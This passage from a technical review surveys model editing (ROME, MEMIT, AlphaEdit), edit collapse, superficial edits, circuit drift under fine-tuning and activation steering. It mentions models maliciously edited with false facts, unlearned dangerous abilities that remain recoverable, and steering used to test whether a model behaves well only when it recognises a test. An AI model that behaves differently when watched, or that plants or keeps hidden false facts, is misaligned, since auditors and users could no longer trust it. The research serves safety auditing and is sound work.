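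| Same, but the model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 55.6% |

The biggest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it endlessly, while others produced contradictions, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Repetition is a defect, but it doesn't mean the edit failed to change the fact.

The best-known figure from this work is an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. The 38.5% is an average over six methods, two of which store new facts in added components and scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. The four that change existing weights averaged 52%, so the conventional tests still greatly overstated their success.

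### How damage builds up

Each ROME edit also slightly changes the layer's output for other keys. One such change may be harmless, but many can add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated output by 2% of the size of a typical edit. After 1,000 edits, the total shift would be about √1000 × 2% = 63% of the size of a typical edit if the shifts point in random directions, and 20 times that size if they all point the same way.

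Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply five batches of 20 edits to Llama-3-8B, the first batch initially had a high success rate, but it fell sharply as they added the others. With 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT each had success rates of 0.2% or less in all three models tested.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to changes in two properties of the edited matrix, its norm and its condition number, which both grow as updates accumulate. The norm measures the overall size of the matrix's entries. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches an input, ignoring directions that it removes entirely. As this ratio grows, the matrix exaggerates some differences between inputs relative to others. Both rose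 substantially in Llama-3-8B under ROME and MEMIT.

MEMIT reduces the interference by solving for many edits together and spreading the changes over several MLP layers. In each layer, the update is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys for the new facts, $V_1$ contains the desired outputs, and $C$ is the covariance of existing keys, as in ROME. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new output to be exactly right, while MEMIT allows some error so that the outputs for other keys change less. For a single new key that has length 1 and is an eigenvector of $C$, the layer makes 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% of the desired change if the eigenvalue is 0.25, and 20% if it is 4.

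This compromise only partly protects other facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME caused almost three times as many earlier edits to be forgotten as MEMIT did. But even with MEMIT, accuracy on similar facts declined continuously over a long series of single edits to GPT-J.

### AlphaEdit's projection and its guarantee

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a hard constraint. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. To do this, they decompose $K_0K_0^\top$ into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the keys use it. They keep the directions whose eigenvalue is below 0.01 as the columns of $\hat{U}$, and build a projection from them:

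$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

Multiplying an update by $P$ removes its effect on every direction that the stored keys use. The method then looks for the update that minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the new edits work, the next keeps the update small, and the last protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits.

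Suppose all stored keys point along (1, 0) and the new key is (0.8, 0.6). The smallest update that changes the new key's output by $r$ also changes the output for the stored key (1, 0) by $0.8r$. AlphaEdit can use only the second coordinate, so it adds $r/0.6$ times that coordinate to the output (ignoring the term that keeps updates small). The new key's output still changes by $r$, and the stored key's output doesn't change. But the output for a key that isn't in the sample, such as (0.6, 0.8), changes by $0.8r/0.6 \approx 1.33r$, compared with $0.96r$ under the first update.

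The guarantee therefore covers only keys that lie within the sampled directions. It is approximate because the remaining directions can have eigenvalues up to the cut-off of 0.01, and it would be exact only if those eigenvalues were zero. Earlier edits have weaker protection, from a penalty, and all new edits must share the same limited set of free directions.

AlphaEdit was still a large improvement. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, it scored 98.9% on edit success and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. General ability held up after 3,000 edits. But the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so AlphaEdit failed to protect many neighbouring facts.

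### When edited models collapse

The difference between MEMIT and AlphaEdit can be large after far fewer edits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their mistakes on medical exam questions, then tested them on trivia (TriviaQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Test | Before editing | 100 MEMIT edits | 100 AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
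| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 51.9 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 33.8 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 64.6 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 32.4 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 81.9 | 1.1 | 83.6 |

After 50 MEMIT edits, the Llama models' scores had already fallen to zero and the models were producing random punctuation. AlphaEdit avoided this, but after 100 edits, Qwen's accuracy on medical questions from outside the edited set fell by 28.3%. Even single edits often failed, and most methods corrected fewer than half of the mistakes they targeted.

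Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran AlphaEdit's official code and confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, however, edit success was between 48% and 49% in all four models tested, about what a model with no preference between the old and new answers would score. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones.

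GPT-J's edit success returned to 97.8% at 10,000 edits, which would be strange if the first 5,000 had ruined the model. Suresh and Hariharan can't rule out a fault in the evaluation. They also report that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3, but the test apparently didn't work on that model, which had a success score of 46% before any editing, compared with 8% to 22% for the models where AlphaEdit worked. The edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their success scores matched those in the original paper. The cause could be a bug in the code or real damage that the usual scores don't detect.

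### Judging evidence about facts nobody edited

Editing can also cause harm without an obvious collapse. Many deployed models consult retrieved documents, so they need to decide whether to believe a document that contradicts what they remember. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* *from bad*, tested whether editing some facts affects this decision for others. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the measure is

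$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

Here $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model gives from memory and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing answer. A value of 2 means the model assigns the competing answer about 7.4 times the probability of the answer from memory. Each question came with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, one presented the competing answer as a genuine update, one stated the competing answer as a plain false claim, and one backed it with unsupported claims of authority.

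The main experiment made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects. The editing methods included MEMIT and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Average values of $M$ were misleading because $M$ rose for some facts and fell for others, so its spread was more informative. On plain false claims, the spread fell by 36% with a cautious LoRA setting and by 38% with MEMIT, so the model distinguished less between facts.

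A smaller spread would be harmless if the model were still most confident in the decisions it got right. To check this, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and measured the error rate among the most confident ones, then remeasured it as less confident ones were added. The area under the resulting curve is larger when confidence is a worse guide to accuracy.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in area |
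|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as an edit | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Severe random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

Error on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 0.217 to 0.342, while overall error rose much less. The increase in error would therefore be largest for a system that answered only when its confidence was high.

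MEMIT seems a stronger case than cautious LoRA, which Anand considers the clearest. MEMIT barely affected perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lowered MMLU only slightly. Yet it harmed the model's judgement of evidence more than random noise severe enough to ruin the model. Anand prefers cautious LoRA because it left MMLU unchanged, but it almost tripled perplexity. Random noise that did similar damage to perplexity caused about 80% as much harm to the model's judgement of evidence.

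The effect also appeared when the model wrote answers using retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.454 after MEMIT and to 0.471 after cautious LoRA. The test was deliberately hard, since every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The measure correctly ranked five versions of the model by their performance on this test, but for MEMIT it couldn't predict which individual facts would fail.

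MEMIT changed five layers, and no single layer was responsible. Applying any one of the five updates alone had almost no effect on the spread, and leaving one out removed only about half of the effect. The harm also appeared in Mistral-7B, but its size varied threefold with the order of the same 1,000 edits.

In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand ran, MMLU scores collapsed to about the 0.25 expected from guessing. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 0.275 for AlphaEdit on Qwen, 0.2425 for MEMIT on Mistral and 0.2125 for a more aggressive LoRA setting on Mistral. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and locality looked normal, so the standard tests did not detect the collapse.

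Anand estimated the statistics on existing keys from a smaller sample than usual, which may have put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. But Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) also found in *KLOD* that AlphaEdit failed on this Qwen model, with 0% edit success after 3,000 CounterFact edits. Suresh and Hariharan got 99.8% on a smaller Qwen2.5 model after 2,000 edits, so success on one model doesn't reliably predict success on others, even in the same family.

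### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can pass the standard tests and still give the old answer to some prompts. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one example, they edit a model to complete "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". It does so, but returns to "Joe Biden" if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

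The researchers also tried starting prompts with repetitions of the old answer or with a Wikipedia summary about it. With the summaries, the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in 52.8% after MEMIT edits. These rates don't show how common the problem is among all edits, because they built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing.

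To find the cause, they copied activations from runs with the misleading opening into runs without it. In the early layers, the opening weakened the new answer at the last token of the subject but didn't make the old answer dominant there. The old answer came mainly from attention heads in later layers, which added it at the end of the prompt. Setting those heads to zero after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Within each head's output matrix, a small share of directions accounted for much of the old answer, and removing only those directions had a similar but weaker effect.

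This fits the earlier finding that an edit in one place can leave other routes to the old answer intact. But all the misleading openings mention or describe the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying from the prompt, much as name mover heads do, instead of recalling a stored fact. Zeroing the heads can't distinguish copying from recall. Xie and colleagues did find a similar pattern of heads and directions in models trained to forget information.

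In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited models still chose the old answer, using multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and new answers. The table shows results for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
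| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

After editing with RLEdit or UltraEdit, the model could produce the new answer but usually didn't choose it when the alternative was also shown. AlphaEdit did much better, but its edits were sensitive to context. When given a passage that supported the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model.

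Gu and colleagues then ran a second round of edits to replace the new answers with false ones, and a third to restore the new answers. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answers 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third. Correcting a mistaken edit with another edit may therefore not return the model to its earlier state.

### How the builders of editors have responded

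Some developers have adopted more realistic tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure. *EtCon* (2025) tests edited models by having them reason step by step and write complete answers, which another model judges.

Several new methods try to limit the damage. KLOD, a fine-tuning method from Jeong and colleagues, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KLOD, the model's general ability score was 60.8, compared with 62.1 before editing and 25.5 after AlphaEdit. Locality was 44.8%, compared with 1.9% for the most similar earlier method, though success on paraphrases was lower (47.4% against 55.8%). KLOD trains on all 3,000 edits together, so these results don't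 show how well it would handle corrections that arrive over months.

Xu and colleagues multiply the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the outputs, instead of adding an update to it. This leaves the weight matrix's norm and condition number exactly unchanged, and their models kept 95.7% of their general abilities. Preserving the norm and condition number can't fully explain that result, because a random rotation would also preserve them while scrambling every output. The method also penalises changes to existing outputs, and that penalty must explain much of the result.

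In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that general ability declined as edits disrupted the directions that each original weight matrix amplifies most. They report that protecting these directions substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes the stored vectors for particular short word sequences instead of the usual MLP matrices. The edited model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

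Other researchers have changed what they teach the model. Chen and colleagues replaced short medical answers with explanations the model generated from reference texts. This improved average performance by 6% to 11%, depending on the model. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces new facts through stories and trains the model on questions that require several steps. It reports no loss on MMLU and only modest forgetting over five batches of edits.

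*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that models edited with whole passages struggle to recall the facts without the surrounding text, especially facts near the end of the passage. During training, the earlier sentences are in the model's context, which can make a later fact easy to predict before the model has learned it.

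## What further training does to circuits and to edits

Further fine-tuning could undermine editing in two ways. A circuit may move during training, so someone who locates the parts behind a behaviour and then trains only those may be training the wrong parts. An edit that works now may also stop working after the next round of fine-tuning.

### How far circuits move

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B while fine-tuning them on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing pronouns. The training also tried to preserve performance on a second task, usually OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. They treated each weight matrix in a head or MLP layer as a separate component, and measured movement with circuit distance:

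$$\text{CD} = \sum_{e} \big|\, I_{\theta}(e) - I_{\theta'}(e) \,\big|$$

Here $I_\theta(e)$ is the size of the change in output from patching connection $e$ in the model with weights $\theta$, and $\theta'$ is the weights after some training. If one connection's effect falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance before scaling is 0.6.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes a second measure, circuit stability, which keeps the weights fixed. It measures how similarly two circuits rank the connections when each circuit is found on a different random sample of a fifth of the data. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

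The table shows five tasks in Mistral-7B, with distances in multiples of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern (induction) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
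| Choosing a pronoun | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Attention parts moved further than MLP parts on every reported task except pronouns. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to relocate skills that depend on attention, while factual knowledge in MLP layers mostly stays where it is. Circuits moved even on examples the model already answered correctly.

Some of this movement may be noise from repeating the search. The stability scores show that attention rankings are less repeatable, so a new search on an unchanged model would also produce some distance, probably more for attention. Chen and colleagues don't report this baseline distance.

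To check whether small samples were to blame, they increased the IOI dataset from 500 examples to 100,000. Attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but attention distance hardly changed (1.57 to 1.50). Sampling noise should have shrunk much more, so this is fairly good evidence of real movement. The test doesn't rule out noise from the search method, which trains a mask over the connections and may give a different result each time.

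The comparison between attention and MLP layers is less reliable. The published formula sums the changes without dividing by the number of connections. Attention components outnumber MLP components by dozens to one, so the two totals may not be comparable.

### Stable components with changing connections

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on arithmetic and other maths tasks that the models initially did badly on. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. The components in the circuit mostly stayed the same, while the connections changed at two to three times the rate. Most of the changes were in the middle and later layers. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning mainly adds components to an existing circuit,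 but those studies used tasks the models could already do.

Some of the difference between components and connections is to be expected, because a component normally stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does. Even random reshuffling would therefore change connections faster. A change in connections also doesn't necessarily mean a change in mechanism, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in a single model that do the same computation with different connections.

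EAP-IG finds the same circuit each time it is run on the same data and weights, but a tiny change in weights can still push connections across the cut-off. Wang and colleagues measured how much circuits changed when they altered the data, but didn't use this as a baseline for the changes during training. The best sign that the changes during training are real is that they slowed as accuracy levelled off, whereas constant reshuffling would not have slowed.

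The clearest case of stability involves induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and attending to the token after it. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) examined a 124-million-parameter model trained first on FineWeb and then on OpenWebText, both collections of web text. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as an average position would get. The same five heads met this threshold before and after the switch, and their attention stayed about as strong.

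Rediscovery noise has little effect on this method, because it applies a fixed test to every head and doesn't search for a best subset. But the method only shows that the heads kept their attention pattern. It would miss changes in their connections to other components, or in how much the model relies on them. Xu also notes that both datasets are English web text and that the second phase was short, at about half a billion tokens. A switch to code or another language might have had a larger effect.

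Xu's result can be compatible with the large induction distance in Mistral-7B, because the same heads may keep doing the same job while training changes which other parts supply their inputs and use their outputs, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest. If so, an intervention on whole heads should remain valid for longer than one on particular connections. The stability Xu found applies only within one model's training. Six small models that Xu trained from different random seeds learned the same retrieval task with different sets of heads.

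### Training located parts and random parts

A circuit's movement during further training matters most to people who use the circuit to decide which weights to train. Chen and colleagues located 800 of the roughly 4,000 components in Mistral-7B and trained only those. For comparison, they trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

On arithmetic, training only the located components and training only random ones both worked better than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage. Accuracy changed little between 500 and 4,000 components, ranging from 71% to 76% for located ones and from 72% to 75% for random ones. The benefit of restricting training may therefore come simply from changing fewer weights.

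This is a strong control for performance on the target task but a weak test of side effects. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, which the training was supposed to preserve, stayed between 24% and 27%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so there was little ability to preserve, however well the components were chosen.

Chen and colleagues also tried unlearning on two targets, WMDP-Bio (a set of questions about hazardous biology) and the induction task. They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the target, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

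| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | all | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| WMDP-Bio | random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP-Bio | located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | all | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Locating the components improved forgetting by 0.020 on biology and 0.003 on induction. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to MLP circuits moving less, so that components located earlier are still roughly the right ones for factual knowledge. They call the success of earlier localisation methods an illusion, because researchers mostly tested them on facts. That seems too harsh, because if the components behind factual knowledge stay in place, locating them first is a sensible way to edit facts. Guo and colleagues' success with the lookup layers in *Mechanistic Unlearning* is consistent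 with this. However, two tasks and a gap of 0.020 are weak evidence for a general rule about knowledge and skills.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the trained version, and trained only those components in the original. On arithmetic, this gave a clear advantage on both the target task and OpenBookQA. They take this as confirmation that the earlier circuits failed because they were out of date. Another possible explanation is that the original model was too poor at arithmetic to yield a useful circuit. An appendix lists arithmetic among the tasks where the model started with less than 40% accuracy, and a circuit from a model that usually gets the answer wrong may be a poor guide to which components to train, even if the circuit stays the same during training.

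Wang and colleagues' results also support using information from after training. Their CircuitLoRA method compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning, picks the five layers whose connections changed most, and gives those layers larger LoRA additions in a new run. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.5% when the five layers were chosen at random. On number sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. The gap was much smaller on multiplication and division (96.0% and 95.5%). Wang and colleagues list separate learning rates for CircuitLoRA's chosen layers but don't say whether the random layers had the same ones, so some of the advantage could come from the learning rates.

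Both methods require fine-tuning the model first to learn how to fine-tune it, which removes most of their practical benefit. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this in one experiment on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, where they chose layers by combining the circuits for the two separate operations. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% with the two-step task's own circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to use the weights before training to predict the later circuit directly. Its predictions were closer to the circuits of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B than the predictions of the other methods it tested.

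### Behaviour can disappear long before its representation

A behaviour may also stop while the internal representations behind it remain. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial language in which every symbol can expand into several interchangeable pairs of lower-level symbols. They trained a transformer on the full language, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the expansions.

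The model quickly stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when one appeared in the prompt, the model still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and used it to predict what came next. The internal representations of deleted and permitted expansions stayed almost identical until the model had trained for orders of magnitude more steps.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap with two kinds of weight change. Their optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all push in one direction, the distance after $t$ steps is proportional to $\eta t$. If they point in random directions, it is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a given distance $d$ is therefore

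$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

If the learning rate is ten times lower, a steady push needs ten times as many steps to move the weights the same distance, and random drift needs a hundred times as many. Across three learning rates, the suppression of behaviour scaled as a steady push would, while the loss of representations scaled as random drift would. In another test, Luo and colleagues prevented training from further lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely. The representations still faded on the same schedule, which is good evidence that random drift causes the loss.

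They found the same order of events in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It had stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. Until then, the model recovered its French almost immediately when French text returned to the training data. In two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw a similar delay only in some cases.

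Luo and colleagues applied the same tests at every checkpoint and never searched for a circuit, so rediscovery noise is not a problem here. In the artificial language, they also repeated the runs with several seeds and compared the similarity scores with those for symbols that mean different things. But they measured representations, which could stay the same while the heads and connections that use them change. Their main results also come from training on a narrower version of the original data, and training on new material might disturb representations sooner.

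When someone tries to remove a dangerous ability, the model can therefore pass every behavioural test early in fine-tuning and still have most of what it needs to relearn the ability.

### How many edits last

Fine-tuning can also undo a weight edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits, dataset and type of fine-tuning. Most of the fine-tuning used commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows what percentage of 100 edits worked on zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

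| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama2-7B, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced edit success from 93.23% to 50.45%. The differences between models were even larger. Averaged over both editing methods and three numbers of edits, GPT-J lost 4.5% of its edit success after full fine-tuning, GPT2-XL lost 35% and Llama2 lost 74%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger MLP matrices may protect its edits, but the matrices they compare differ by only about 14% in one dimension, which seems too little to explain the gap.

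In Llama2, full fine-tuning may have damaged factual recall in general instead of undoing the edits. On CounterFact, where a score near 50% means neither the old nor the new answer is clearly more likely, success was 20% before editing and 87% to 100% after AlphaEdit. Full fine-tuning lowered success to about 48%, whatever the number of edits. If the old facts had returned, it should have fallen towards 20%. In GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit's success did fall to about 20%, so the old answer was again more likely than the new one for most facts.

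Average success can hide changes in both directions, so Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but not after}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 18 of those fail and 3 of the other 10 start to work. The success rate falls by 15 points, to 75%, but the flip ratio, the share of working edits that later fail, is 18/90 = 20%. In experiments, some failed edits did start to work after fine-tuning, perhaps because fine-tuning removed other edits that had interfered with them.

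The measure is useful, but the reported values are hard to trust. The highest is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. In the same experiment, success fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, which would require at least 44% of the working edits to fail. The 25.27% and the success rates can both be right only if the paper defines success differently for each. The success rates are probably more reliable.

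### Comparison with facts from pretraining

Edits might fade only because fine-tuning makes models forget facts of every kind. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this by tracking edited facts alongside facts the model had learned in pretraining. They edited 50 facts that the model had known confidently, chose 100 others as a comparison, and removed fine-tuning text that shared key words with either set.

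After instruction fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B, the model still gave the right answer for these shares of the facts:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Facts from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into edits. Its edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts in these experiments, so edits aren't inevitably fragile. But in GPT-2 XL, they lasted less well when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements. ROME's edits lasted better than the other methods' edits when the data consisted of such statements, which resemble the prompts used for editing, but were among the least durable when it consisted of web text, film reviews or instructions.

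A model's confidence in an edited fact is a poor guide to how long the edit will last. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL output "Apple" as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" rose to 99.2%, compared with 25.8% for "Microsoft" in the original model. After fine-tuning for 1.2 passes through unrelated web text, the probability of "Apple" fell to 4.9%. The most likely answer was then "Intel", and "Microsoft" was not among the top three. When edits faded, the model usually switched to a related wrong answer and seldom returned to the original one. Fine-tuning is a poor way to repair a maliciously edited model because it may leave the false fact in place, as it mostly did in GPT-J, or replace it with another falsehood.

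Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many phrasings and spread them over many layers, whereas ROME changes one layer using one phrasing. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by editing with more varied phrasings.

### Why edits fade

Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation for AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. They argue that these directions barely affect the fine-tuning loss, so training can overwrite them without penalty. The trouble is that a direction with no effect on the loss also gives training no reason to change it. In plain gradient descent, the update to a weight matrix is

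$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_j \delta_j k_j^\top$$

where $k_j$ is a key from the fine-tuning data and $\delta_j$ is the gradient at the layer's output. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every $k_j$, then $\Delta W u = 0$, and whatever AlphaEdit stored along $u$ stays as it was. Adam and LoRA can both spill changes into unused directions, and new data may use directions that AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample didn't, so the explanation could still be partly right. But it can't account for Llama2, where full fine-tuning removed MEMIT's edits just as thoroughly.

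Another possibility is that fine-tuning changes the key. An edit works only if the subject produces roughly the same neuron activations as when the edit was made, and those activations depend on all the earlier layers. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments supports this. They fine-tuned only the layers of Llama2 that AlphaEdit hadn't touched, so the edited matrices didn't change. Success on CounterFact still fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 60% with 1,000.

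They also report that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them, but this may come from a mistake in the table. The table's success rates for training every layer of Llama2, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to the main results for GPT2-XL. The main results for Llama2 with LoRA and a variant called DoRA are 61% to 66% with 100 edits and 52% to 57% with 1,000. By those figures, training only some layers removes no more edits than training all of them.

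Wen and Zhang had more success at preserving edits by freezing layers. They edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, froze every layer up to a chosen point, and fine-tuned the rest. More edits lasted when they froze more layers, and when they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. This fits the idea that keys matter, because everything before the edit stayed fixed and the subject kept producing the same key. However, the model learns more slowly because fewer layers can adapt to the new task, and the method would fail if edits were spread through the whole model.

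Cheng and colleagues suggest two alternatives that they haven't tested. One penalises fine-tuning for shifting activations in the edited layers, and the other removes the part of each update that would interfere with the edits. Both require the person fine-tuning the model to know which edits it contains, and someone who downloads an edited model may not know.

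## Changing behaviour by steering activations

Steering avoids some of the problems of weight edits because it leaves the stored weights unchanged, and whoever runs the model can weaken it or switch it off. But the same vector can help on one input and backfire on another, and its label may not describe what it changes. That uncertainty matters most in safety audits. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has used steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

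### Building and applying a vector

A widely used recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The researcher writes pairs of prompts that are alike except for the target behaviour, such as the same multiple-choice question followed by a flattering answer and by a frank one. The model processes both versions, and the researcher saves the residual stream at one layer and token position. With $N$ pairs, the vector is the average on one side minus the average on the other:

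$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Averaging should cancel differences between questions and leave whatever consistently separates the two sides, which can include incidental differences in wording as well as the behaviour itself. The second formula describes the intervention. As the model generates text, the researcher rescales $v$ to length 1, multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$, and adds the result to the residual stream $h$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour.

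Steering methods differ in where, when and how they change activations. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add the vector at every generated token, in the layer where a linear probe best detects the behaviour. Other methods add vectors at many layers, or remove a direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. Preventative steering, which *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examines, adds the vector during fine-tuning instead, so that its influence ends up in the weights.

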